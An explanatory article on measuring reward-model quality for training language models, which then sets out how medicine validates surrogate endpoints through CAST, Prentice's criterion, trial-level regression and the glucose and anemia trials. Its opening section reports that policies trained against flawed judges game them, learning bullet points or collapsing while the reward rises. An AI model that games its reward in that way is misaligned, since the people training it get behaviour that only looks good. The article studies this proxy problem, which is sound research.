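When a reward model writes out its reasoning, a benchmark can check that reasoning as well as the final preference. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) describes a judge that correctly prefers a comforting reply to a clinical one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points. An ordinary benchmark would give this judge full credit, but a policy trained with it would learn to write bullet points.

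They call this *spurious correctness*. To measure it, they had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each labeled comparison, based on human reviewers' comments when available, and then check whether each judge's reasoning identified the same decisive difference as the reference. Their *fidelity score* is the share of comparisons where both the label and the reasoning are right.

Lai and colleagues' study was prompted by a comparison of two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. They agreed with 74.7% and 74.1% of the labels in HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and their scores were about as close on two other benchmarks. But when RRM-32B chose the right answer on HelpSteer3, its reasoning was unsound 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO, rewarding it when the judge chose its answer over a fixed reference answer.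 The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation, while the performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

They also trained new judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version earned a reward for every correct label, while the other, R-Align, earned it only if its reasoning was also sound. The table gives percentages on HelpSteer3 and the trained policy's average score on eight tests. Before training, the policy scored 53.9.

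| Judge | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Across these six judges and RRM-32B, the correlation with the policy's score was between 0.22 and 0.38 for label accuracy and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the fidelity score, depending on the benchmark.

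That contrast depends heavily on one run. Without RRM-32B, the correlations for label accuracy rise to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 on the three benchmarks, and those for the fidelity score become 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. The fidelity score still has the higher correlation on all three, but six related judges are too few to estimate the difference reliably. The controlled comparison is better evidence. Rewarding sound reasoning improved the final policy by 2.1 points at the smaller size and 2.3 at the larger, while label accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by less than a point.

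Even so, the R-Align judges learned from explanations written by Gemini-3-Pro, so some of their advantage may be knowledge from a stronger model. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote and graded the benchmark's explanations. Its verdicts largely matched those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90), which is encouraging, but the check covered only 53 examples. Assessing a judge's reasons is still sensible, because they give some indication of how it will treat answers outside the test set.

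### Measures that avoid training altogether

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compares whole policies instead of individual outputs. Its Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a candidate reward agrees with the order of an automatically generated series of policies, each at least as good as the one before. This requires neither reinforcement learning on the candidate reward nor access to the true reward, and it keeps training failures from being counted against the reward. In gridworlds and continuous control tasks, the coefficient measured reward quality better than existing metrics.

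Comparing policies is appealing because a reward can rank individual outputs correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. But no one has published a test of the measure on language models, where it is much harder to produce a series of policies that is certain to improve.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, an older relative, needs human preferences between pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's behavior. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it as

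$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person rates as equal. With no ties, the coefficient is twice the ranking accuracy minus one, so it has the same weaknesses as accuracy.

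In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), researchers used this coefficient to filter rewards for agents in a racing game. They calculated it from a vision-language model's preferences and tested whether it predicted which trained agents the same model would favor. It did comfortably better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. They had fewer than that for most of their search, so they concluded that the filter had probably not helped much.

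### Why the figures disagree

The published correlations between accuracy and final results range from about 0.2 to almost 0.9, but chance could explain much of that spread. The next table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated as if the reward models in each test were independent.

| Test | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
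| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, PPO, HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The last four intervals overlap almost completely. Many of the reward models in these tests share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. Such comparisons can't settle much. For example, scores on the counseling-dialogue benchmark introduced in *PRMB* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The p-values of 0.036 and 0.067 correspond to nine reward models, and swapping two of them in one ranking could account for the difference.

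The spread of the scores matters as well. If the relationship between benchmark score and result is linear with constant scatter, testing reward models whose scores vary only $u$ times as much changes a correlation of $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If benchmark scores correlate with the performance of trained models at $r = 0.87$ across a wide range of reward models, the correlation falls to 0.51 among reward models whose scores have a third of the standard deviation ($u = 1/3$), although a given difference in score is exactly as informative. Malik and colleagues included a wide range, from deliberately spoiled reward models to the best available. In the study by Lai and colleagues, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 72.9% to 76.3%. Developers usually choose from a narrow range too, because they have already discarded the bad candidates.

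Noise in the training results lowers correlations further, and several of these studies give only one final score per reward model. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but those don't cover variation between PPO runs. The policy trained with one of their reward models scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, which suggests training was unstable.

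Shared errors raise the correlation between benchmark scores and the performance of trained models. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the proxies and the simulated truth had the same architecture and mostly the same labels. Ma and colleagues used the same questions and criteria for the benchmark and the final test. The choice of judge can also change the correlation greatly, as it did when Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model.

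### What a benchmark score can be used for

Benchmarks are good for rejecting bad reward models. The three reward models that Malik and colleagues degraded scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and under PPO they did worse than every matched reward model. Benchmarks are also reasonable for choosing a reward model for best-of-n with a few dozen candidates or fewer, if the benchmark's prompts resemble the intended task. The evidence doesn't extend to thousands of candidates, where errors at the top of the ranking matter more.

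For reinforcement learning, the benchmark score is useful for shortlisting reward models but not for making the final choice. The results for Skywork and InternLM2 show that a lead of one or two points is no reason to prefer a reward model. Malik and colleagues recommend taking the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model and applying them to a base model from the policy's own lineage. This takes little extra work for anyone who already trains reward models. Harm-aware accuracy and reward variance can help narrow the shortlist because they take the starting policy into account.

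The last step is to train with each of the few remaining reward models, preferably more than once, and measure the true objective at stopping points fixed in advance. Repeating the runs matters most when the candidates are as close as the nine matched reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

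## How medicine validates surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers also found that a proxy could agree with the outcome they cared about and still be a bad target. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish individual-level surrogacy, where the marker tracks the outcome across patients, so that people with better values live longer, from trial-level surrogacy, where a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. Any group of patients can provide evidence of the first, much as a set of labeled answers does for a reward model, but evidence of the second normally has to come from several randomized trials that measured both the marker and the outcome.

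### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats from the lower chambers. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this would save lives.

Enrollment began in June 1987 at 27 centers, which planned to randomize 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them the study drugs openly, to find one that worked. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a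 placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the marker.

In April 1989, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, which the next table divides by cause.

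| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs improved the marker but more than doubled the death rate. The recovered fraction is therefore negative, no matter how many lives a treatment chosen for its effect on survival would have saved.

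Doctors already knew that these drugs could make heart rhythms worse in some patients, but the final analysis did not establish how they caused the extra deaths. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, writes that advertisements had played down the risk of worse rhythms. By the manufacturers' estimate, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs when the news broke. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but this part also ended early, in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

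A trial designed only to measure the marker would probably have missed the danger. With 100 patients in each arm and the same follow-up, one would expect about eight deaths on encainide or flecainide and three or four on placebo, a difference that chance often produces.

### Prentice's criterion

In the same month that CAST stopped giving the two drugs, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a formal definition of a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the marker, $T$ the outcome and $f$ a probability distribution, this means

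$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

The marker has the same distribution in both arms exactly when the outcome does. To check this in a trial, researchers look for four things: the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the marker, the marker predicts the outcome, and the treatment provides no further information about the outcome once the marker is known:

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

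This last condition requires the marker to capture the treatment's whole effect, which distinguishes Prentice's approach from checking only that the marker predicts the outcome.

Even a marker that captures the whole effect can mislead if it has more than two levels. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, give an artificial example of a marker with three levels. The bad outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at these levels, whichever treatment they receive. The treatment moves many patients out of the middle level, some to the lowest and some to the highest. This changes the marker's distribution a great deal, but in each arm 280 of 500 patients have the bad outcome.

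Comparing patients with the same marker value also loses some of the protection of randomization, because doctors measure the marker after treatment starts. Suppose a drug suppresses extra beats only in milder cases. Patients who still have extra beats on the drug are then sicker, on average, than those who have them on placebo, so the drug looks worse than it is. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) discusses principal stratification, which avoids this problem by grouping patients by the marker values they would have under each treatment. But each patient receives only one treatment, so one of the two values is always missing, and researchers have to infer it using assumptions they usually can't test.

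### The proportion of the effect explained

Prentice's last condition also requires researchers to prove that something is absent. In a small trial, the treatment's remaining effect can fail to reach significance simply because there are too few patients. In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin therefore proposed estimating how much of the effect the marker accounts for. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ its effect after adjusting for the marker. The *proportion explained* is

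$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

A value of 1 means that nothing remains after the adjustment, and a value of 0 means that the adjustment makes no difference.

Buyse and Molenberghs calculate the proportion explained for a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease. The drug was harmful: 47 of 87 patients taking it lost at least three lines of vision on an eye chart within a year, compared with 39 of 103 on placebo. The marker was a loss of at least two lines at six months. Adjusting for this marker reduced the odds ratio for the treatment's effect from 1.93 to 1.44, which was no longer significant. On the logarithmic scale, these effects are 0.66 and 0.36, so the proportion explained is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Even with ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.75.

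An estimate of 4.35 sounds impossible for a proportion, but sampling error is only part of the reason. Suppose the marker and the outcome are normally distributed and standardized, with a correlation of $\rho$ within each arm. If the treatment's effect on the marker is $\alpha$, then

$$\beta_S = \beta - \rho\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad PE = \frac{\rho\,\alpha}{\beta}$$

This ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If $\rho = 0.8$ and the treatment improves the marker by 0.5, the expected benefit is 0.4. If the real benefit is only 0.2, because side effects cancel the rest, the proportion explained is 2. If the treatment does harm, with an effect of −0.1, the proportion is −4. The ratio is a true proportion only when the treatment's effect through the marker and its effects through all other routes are in the same direction.

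Buyse and Molenberghs recommend reporting both the *relative effect* $\beta/\alpha$ and the correlation $\rho$. In the eye trial, using the number of letters read as both marker and outcome, they estimated a correlation of 0.75 (interval 0.69 to 0.82) and a relative effect of 1.45 (interval −0.48 to 3.39). The 190 patients provide plenty of evidence about how closely the marker and the outcome are related, but only one pair of treatment effects. Even a precise relative effect from one trial would not show whether the same ratio holds for another drug.

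### Trial-level association

The remedy is to use many trials and treat each one as a data point. Buyse, Molenberghs and others published the standard model in 2000, and Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a simpler two-stage version that is easier to compute. Researchers first estimate the treatment's effect on the marker, $\Delta_S$, and on the outcome, $\Delta_T$, in each trial. They then fit a line across the trials:

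$$\Delta_T = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \Delta_S + e, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(\Delta_T)}$$

The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the marker predict. (The full model also lets each trial's average marker value without treatment help with the prediction.)

Here are six invented trials of different treatments. Each is large enough that sampling error can be ignored.

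| Trial | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the marker (points) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

The average fall is 7 points and the average number of deaths prevented is 6. The products of each trial's two deviations from these averages add up to 70, and the squared deviations in the marker also add up to 70, so the slope is 70/70, or 1. The line passes through the averages, so its intercept is 6 − 7 = −1. The squared deviations in deaths prevented add up to 82, and the squared deviations from the line add up to 12. The trial-level R² is therefore 1 − 12/82, or 0.85.

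*Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships that vary across treatment* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) uses three criteria for a good surrogate. The slope should differ from zero, the intercept should be zero (so that no effect on the marker implies no effect on the outcome), and there should be no scatter around the line. In the invented trials, the slope's 95% interval is 0.4 to 1.6, and the intercept's interval is wide but includes zero. The scatter is not zero; its standard deviation is 1.7 deaths per 1,000.

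In real trials, sampling error can make the R² of a simple fitted line misleading, as it can with proxy metrics in online experiments. The full models account for this error.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A high R² does not tell a company how much its new drug has to improve the marker. The *surrogate threshold effect* does. It is the smallest effect on the marker from which one can predict a benefit on the outcome with confidence. With $N$ trials, it is the smallest $s$ at which the lower end of the 95% prediction interval reaches zero:

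$$\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 s - t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(s-\bar s)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}} = 0$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scatter, $\bar s$ is the average effect on the marker, and $t$ is 2.78 for six trials. In the example, the threshold is a fall of 6.2 points. A new drug that lowers the marker by 8 points should prevent about 7 deaths per 1,000, with an interval of 1.8 to 12.2. One that lowers it by 5 points should prevent about 4, but the interval of −1.3 to 9.3 includes harm.

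With four copies of each trial, R² would still be 0.85, but the threshold would fall from 6.2 points to 4.2 because 24 trials determine the line and its scatter more precisely. So one surrogate can be much more useful than another with the same R².

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a related measure, the probability that a new treatment will improve the marker but worsen the outcome. A strong correlation does not make this unlikely if the treatment's effects are small. In the invented trials, a drug that lowered the marker by only 2 points would have about a one-in-three chance of increasing deaths, compared with about 5% for a drug that lowered it by 5 points.

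### How these measures differ from the recovered fraction

The proportion explained and the recovered fraction are both ratios of effects on the true outcome, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about a marker. The proportion explained is the share of a single treatment's effect that the marker accounts for. The recovered fraction compares the treatment someone would choose using the marker with the one they would choose using the true outcome.

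Suppose drug A prevents 2 deaths per 1,000, entirely by improving the marker, and drug B prevents 10 per 1,000 without affecting the marker. The proportion explained for drug A is 1, but anyone choosing by the marker would pick A and prevent 2 deaths per 1,000 instead of 10, a recovered fraction of 0.2. The proportion explained can also be lower than the recovered fraction. If half of every drug's benefit comes through the marker, the proportion explained is 0.5, but the drug that improves the marker most is also the best drug, so the recovered fraction is 1.

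Trial-level association is closer to the recovered fraction. If candidate treatments' true effects on the marker and on the clinical outcome are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the treatment with the largest effect on the marker recovers a fraction $R_{\text{trial}}$ of the possible gain, the square root of the trial-level R², by the same argument as for best-of-n. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a recovered fraction of 0.92, and an R² of 0.03 to 0.17. These fractions measure improvement over the average candidate, not over existing care. They also hold only if the marker trials are large enough to measure each effect accurately.

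### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) calls cases like CAST the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves the marker, and a better marker is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The next table shows how this can happen with an invented drug that suppresses extra heartbeats but has a dangerous side effect, with 1,000 patients in each arm.

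| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with extra beats | 500 | 100 |
| Their risk of death | 10% | 15% |
| Patients without extra beats | 500 | 900 |
| Their risk of death | 4% | 9% |
| Total deaths | 70 | 96 |

In both arms, patients with extra beats are more likely to die. The drug removes the extra beats from 400 patients, which by itself would prevent 24 deaths. But it also adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, which causes 50 deaths. The total effect is 26 extra deaths, and the effect after adjusting for the marker is 50, so the proportion explained is 1 − 50/26, or −0.92.

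A direct harmful effect like this can cause the paradox, and so can confounding. If scarred heart tissue causes both the extra beats and the deaths, and the beats do no damage, suppressing them saves nobody. Even a small harmful side effect would then make the drug harmful overall. CAST can't distinguish between these explanations, because either would produce more deaths among treated patients.

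The paradox can also occur without side effects or confounding, if the treatment improves the marker in some people and the marker matters in others. Suppose a drug improves the marker in 900 of 1,000 patients, whose survival does not depend on the marker. In the other 100, the drug worsens the marker, which raises their risk of death from 10% to 60%. The drug improves the marker on average, and improving everyone's marker would save lives, but the drug causes 50 extra deaths. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that a treatment can do harm even when its average causal effect on the marker and the marker's average causal effect on the outcome are both positive.

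*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging the danger in advance. Might the treatment harm patients in a way that bypasses the marker? Might confounding explain the link between marker and outcome? Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those for whom the marker matters? Answering these questions takes judgment, but it is worth doing before a trial starts. The drugs in CAST were known to risk causing dangerous heart rhythms, so it should have been hard to answer "probably not" to the first question.

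### A weak surrogate and a strong one

Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If no invasive cancer remains at surgery, they have had a *pathological complete response*. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, which Buyse and colleagues review, patients with a complete response had recurrences and other serious events at less than half the rate of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across trials, a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses barely predicted its effect on event-free survival (a trial-level R² of 0.03, with an interval of 0 to 0.25).

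Critics pointed out that there were only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. These are fair objections to concluding that the marker can never work. Some people proposed accepting the marker because it predicts the outcome for individual patients, but these objections don't support doing so.

Buyse and colleagues consider changes in later treatment arguably the most important reason for such gaps. Doctors may give stronger drugs after surgery to patients who did not have a complete response. If those drugs work, a treatment with a low response rate can end up with the same survival as one with a high rate. So even if complete response lies on the causal path to survival, it can fail as a marker, partly because doctors base later treatment on it.

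For kidney disease, the evidence is much stronger. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and its slope is how fast that rate declines. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of patient data from 66 randomized trials, in which the trial-level R² between effects on the three-year slope and effects on kidney failure was 0.97, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.00. A treatment that slowed the decline by 0.75 units a year lowered the hazard of the clinical outcome by about 23%, and the intercept was close to zero.

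Part of this agreement is built in, because the clinical outcome was partly defined by GFR. Besides dialysis and transplants, it included a GFR below 15 and a doubling of creatinine, the blood marker that doctors use to estimate GFR. When the researchers used a stricter outcome that left out the doubling of creatinine, the R² was 0.92, but the interval widened to 0.56 to 0.99. The result also depends on how the slope is defined. Many treatments cause an immediate change in GFR, and a slope that excludes this change had an R² of only 0.55 with the original outcome, though 0.87 with the stricter one. GFR slope is still an unusually well-supported surrogate, but the R² of 0.97 probably overstates how well it predicts outcomes that patients would notice.

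A strong surrogate can shorten a trial by years. After surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about six years for 20% of patients to have a recurrence or die, but 13 years for 20% to die. Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.85 between treatment effects on disease-free survival, which counts both recurrence and death, and treatment effects on overall survival. That analysis covered eight trials and left out one outlying result.

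### Why validation may not carry over to another drug class

A trial-level regression describes only the treatments in the trials it was fitted to. In the invented example, a drug that lowered the marker by 8 points had a prediction interval of 1.8 to 12.2 deaths prevented per 1,000. If a new class of drug lowered the marker just as much but also had a side effect that caused 10 deaths per 1,000, it would probably cause about three more deaths per 1,000 than it prevented. The interval does not account for this risk, because it reflects only the side effects of the older drugs.

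Taylor and colleagues note that effects on LDL cholesterol are a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins, but seem less predictive with other lipid-lowering drugs, such as fibrates.

A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and overall survival was 0.98 in ten older trials. It was 0.46 in a more recent analysis of 22 trials, and the two intervals do not overlap. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link between delaying progression and living longer has weakened because patients now have more effective treatments after their cancer progresses.

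Papanikos and colleagues emphasize differences between drug classes. One analysis that included only modern chemotherapy found a strong association, while a later one that also included targeted drugs found a weaker one. Some of the targeted drugs, the anti-EGFR therapies, are recommended only for patients without certain mutations, so both the treatment and the patients differ. Both explanations could be right.

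Analyzing each class separately avoids mixing unlike drugs, but often leaves too few trials to fit a reliable line. Papanikos and colleagues propose a compromise in which each class has its own slope and intercept, but estimates for classes with little data also draw on data from the others. One version assumes that all the slopes are broadly similar. A more cautious version uses the data to determine whether a class is too different to share information with the others. Both versions can estimate a slope for a class with no trials only by assuming that it resembles the others.

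The same caution applies to evidence against a treatment. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 reappraisal, argues that doctors have applied the CAST result, which came from heart attack survivors, to people with other heart conditions for whom there is no direct evidence.

### What payers and regulators accept

In many countries, a drug has to pass two reviews. A regulator decides whether companies may sell it, and a health technology assessment agency advises on whether the health system should pay for it. Taylor and colleagues describe a framework that assessment agencies widely use, with three levels of evidence:

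| Level | What it requires | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A plausible biological link between marker and outcome | Knowledge of the disease |
| 2 | An association between marker and outcome across patients | Observational studies or trials |
| 1 | An association between treatment effects on the marker and on the outcome | Randomized trials, usually several |

Level 1 evidence is the strongest. To qualify, the trials should cover the same disease, stage of treatment, class of drug and comparison treatment as the decision being made. Before CAST, suppression of extra heartbeats had evidence at levels 2 and 3, as pathological complete response does today.

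There is no international agreement on how strong a level 1 association has to be. Germany's assessment institute, IQWiG, regards a correlation of at least 0.85 (an R² of at least 0.72) as high. It also considers how precise the predictions are, and may accept a surrogate that misses the cut-off if the drug's effect on it exceeds the surrogate threshold effect. The estimates for GFR slope and for disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer pass the cut-off, but the interval for disease-free survival extends below it, to an R² of 0.67.

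Regulators do not always hold surrogates to these standards. According to Taylor and colleagues, recent reviews found that more than half of drug approvals by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency rely on surrogates. The FDA's public table lists more than 100 surrogates for adult diseases, but a surrogate can be listed without strong trial-level evidence. The FDA accepts pathological complete response for accelerated approval as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, despite the R² of 0.03, but it requires evidence of long-term benefit before granting full approval.

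Assessment agencies are more skeptical but inconsistent. A 2021 analysis of 291 reports from nine agencies found that 61 relied on surrogates, and that the agencies varied greatly in how they considered validation. Taylor and colleagues reviewed agencies in six European countries and found that four said they required scientific validation, but only two specified what it should involve. In early 2025, an international group of agencies published joint guidance based on the three-level framework.

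Trial reports often leave readers unable to judge the surrogate. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 17% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. In one review of trials published in leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006, only about a third of those with a surrogate as the primary outcome discussed whether anyone had validated it. Manyara and colleagues' checklist is meant to improve this reporting. They also advise researchers to record the true outcome even when a trial is too small to detect an effect on it, because later analyses can combine the results and may reveal harms.

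For a new class of drug, level 1 evidence usually doesn't exist when the regulator has to decide, because only trials of that class can provide it. Taylor and colleagues suggest making approval and payment conditional, to give companies a reason to keep following patients until the true outcomes are known.

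## Trials that pushed a surrogate harder

The trials that validate a surrogate cover a limited range of treatment effects. To find out what happens beyond that range, some investigators randomly assign patients to a moderate or an aggressive target for the same marker. Each trial provides two points on a curve of patient outcomes against treatment intensity. The usual summary is a hazard ratio, here the rate of bad outcomes under the aggressive target divided by the rate under the moderate one. A value above 1 means the aggressive target did harm.

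### Blood glucose

Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, the share of hemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) tested whether lowering HbA1c protects newly diagnosed patients. *Intensive blood-glucose control with sulphonylureas or insulin compared with conventional treatment* (1998) reports results for 3,867 of them. One group took insulin or a sulfonylurea, a pill that makes the pancreas release more insulin, while the other relied mainly on diet. Over ten years, HbA1c was 7.0% in the first group and 7.9% in the second. Intensive treatment reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes, by 25%. Deaths were 6% lower with intensive treatment, but the confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction to a 10% increase.

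According to *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control*, UKPDS data reinforced a strategy of "the lower, the better". The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial tested that strategy in 10,251 older patients who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) report in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* that doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in one group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other. The groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the investigators stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early.

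In observational studies that Gerstein and colleagues cite, each percentage point of HbA1c is associated with a 12% to 14% higher risk of death. The 1.1-point difference between the groups should therefore have meant about 13% fewer deaths in the group with lower HbA1c, but that group had 22% more. Its nonfatal heart attacks, however, fell by 24%, and the trial's main outcome, which combined them with nonfatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, fell by a non-significant 10%. Someone who chose that combination as the true objective would have concluded that lowering HbA1c further was harmless.

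Two other trials, ADVANCE and the smaller VADT, tested intensive glucose control in patients with established diabetes. *Intensive blood glucose control and vascular outcomes in patients*, by Patel, MacMahon and colleagues, describes ADVANCE, which had 11,140 patients. *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes* describes VADT. The HbA1c figures for VADT come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

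| Trial | HbA1c, intensive | HbA1c, standard | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPDS | 7.0% | 7.9% | 0.94 (0.80 to 1.10) |
| VADT | 6.9% | 8.4% | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |
| ADVANCE | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) |
| ACCORD | 6.4% | 7.5% | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

The patients in these trials differed too much for the last column to be read as a curve that turns upward at the lowest HbA1c. Those in UKPDS had just been diagnosed, while those in ACCORD had had diabetes for about ten years.

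The answer also depends on how long investigators follow patients. *Post-trial monitoring of a randomised controlled trial of intensive glycaemic control* (2024) reports on UKPDS patients for up to 24 years after the trial ended. By then, treatment with insulin or a sulfonylurea had reduced deaths by 10%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 17%. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports that in ACCORD, the difference in total deaths had disappeared after about nine years, but cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more common in the intensive group.

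### Hemoglobin in kidney disease

Damaged kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so many patients with kidney disease become anemic. Drugs that imitate the hormone raise their hemoglobin. Patients with lower hemoglobin have more heart and kidney trouble. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that those running major trials considered a placebo group unnecessary or even unethical, according to *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009).

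In the CHOIR trial, Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006) gave epoetin alfa to 1,432 patients with chronic kidney disease and compared hemoglobin targets of 13.5 and 11.3 grams per deciliter (*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*). The high-target group reached only about 12.6 on average, while the low-target group reached its target. In the high-target group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 in the low-target group. The hazard ratio was 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74), and Singh and colleagues found no additional improvement in quality of life with the higher target.

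TREAT added a placebo group. Pfeffer and colleagues gave 2,012 patients darbepoetin with a target hemoglobin of 13, and gave 2,026 a placebo, with darbepoetin only if their hemoglobin fell below 9. Median hemoglobin was 12.5 in the first group and 10.6 in the second. About as many patients died or had a cardiovascular event on darbepoetin (632) as on placebo (602), a hazard ratio of 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17). But 101 patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68). The benefits were fewer blood transfusions and slightly less fatigue.

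Pfeffer and colleagues argue that CHOIR stopped too early to give a reliable estimate, after 222 events, while TREAT recorded 1,234. The criticism is fair, because a trial that stops when the harm looks large tends to overestimate it, for the same reason that the best of several estimates tends to be too high (the winner's curse). ACCORD also stopped early, so its 22% estimate may be too high as well.

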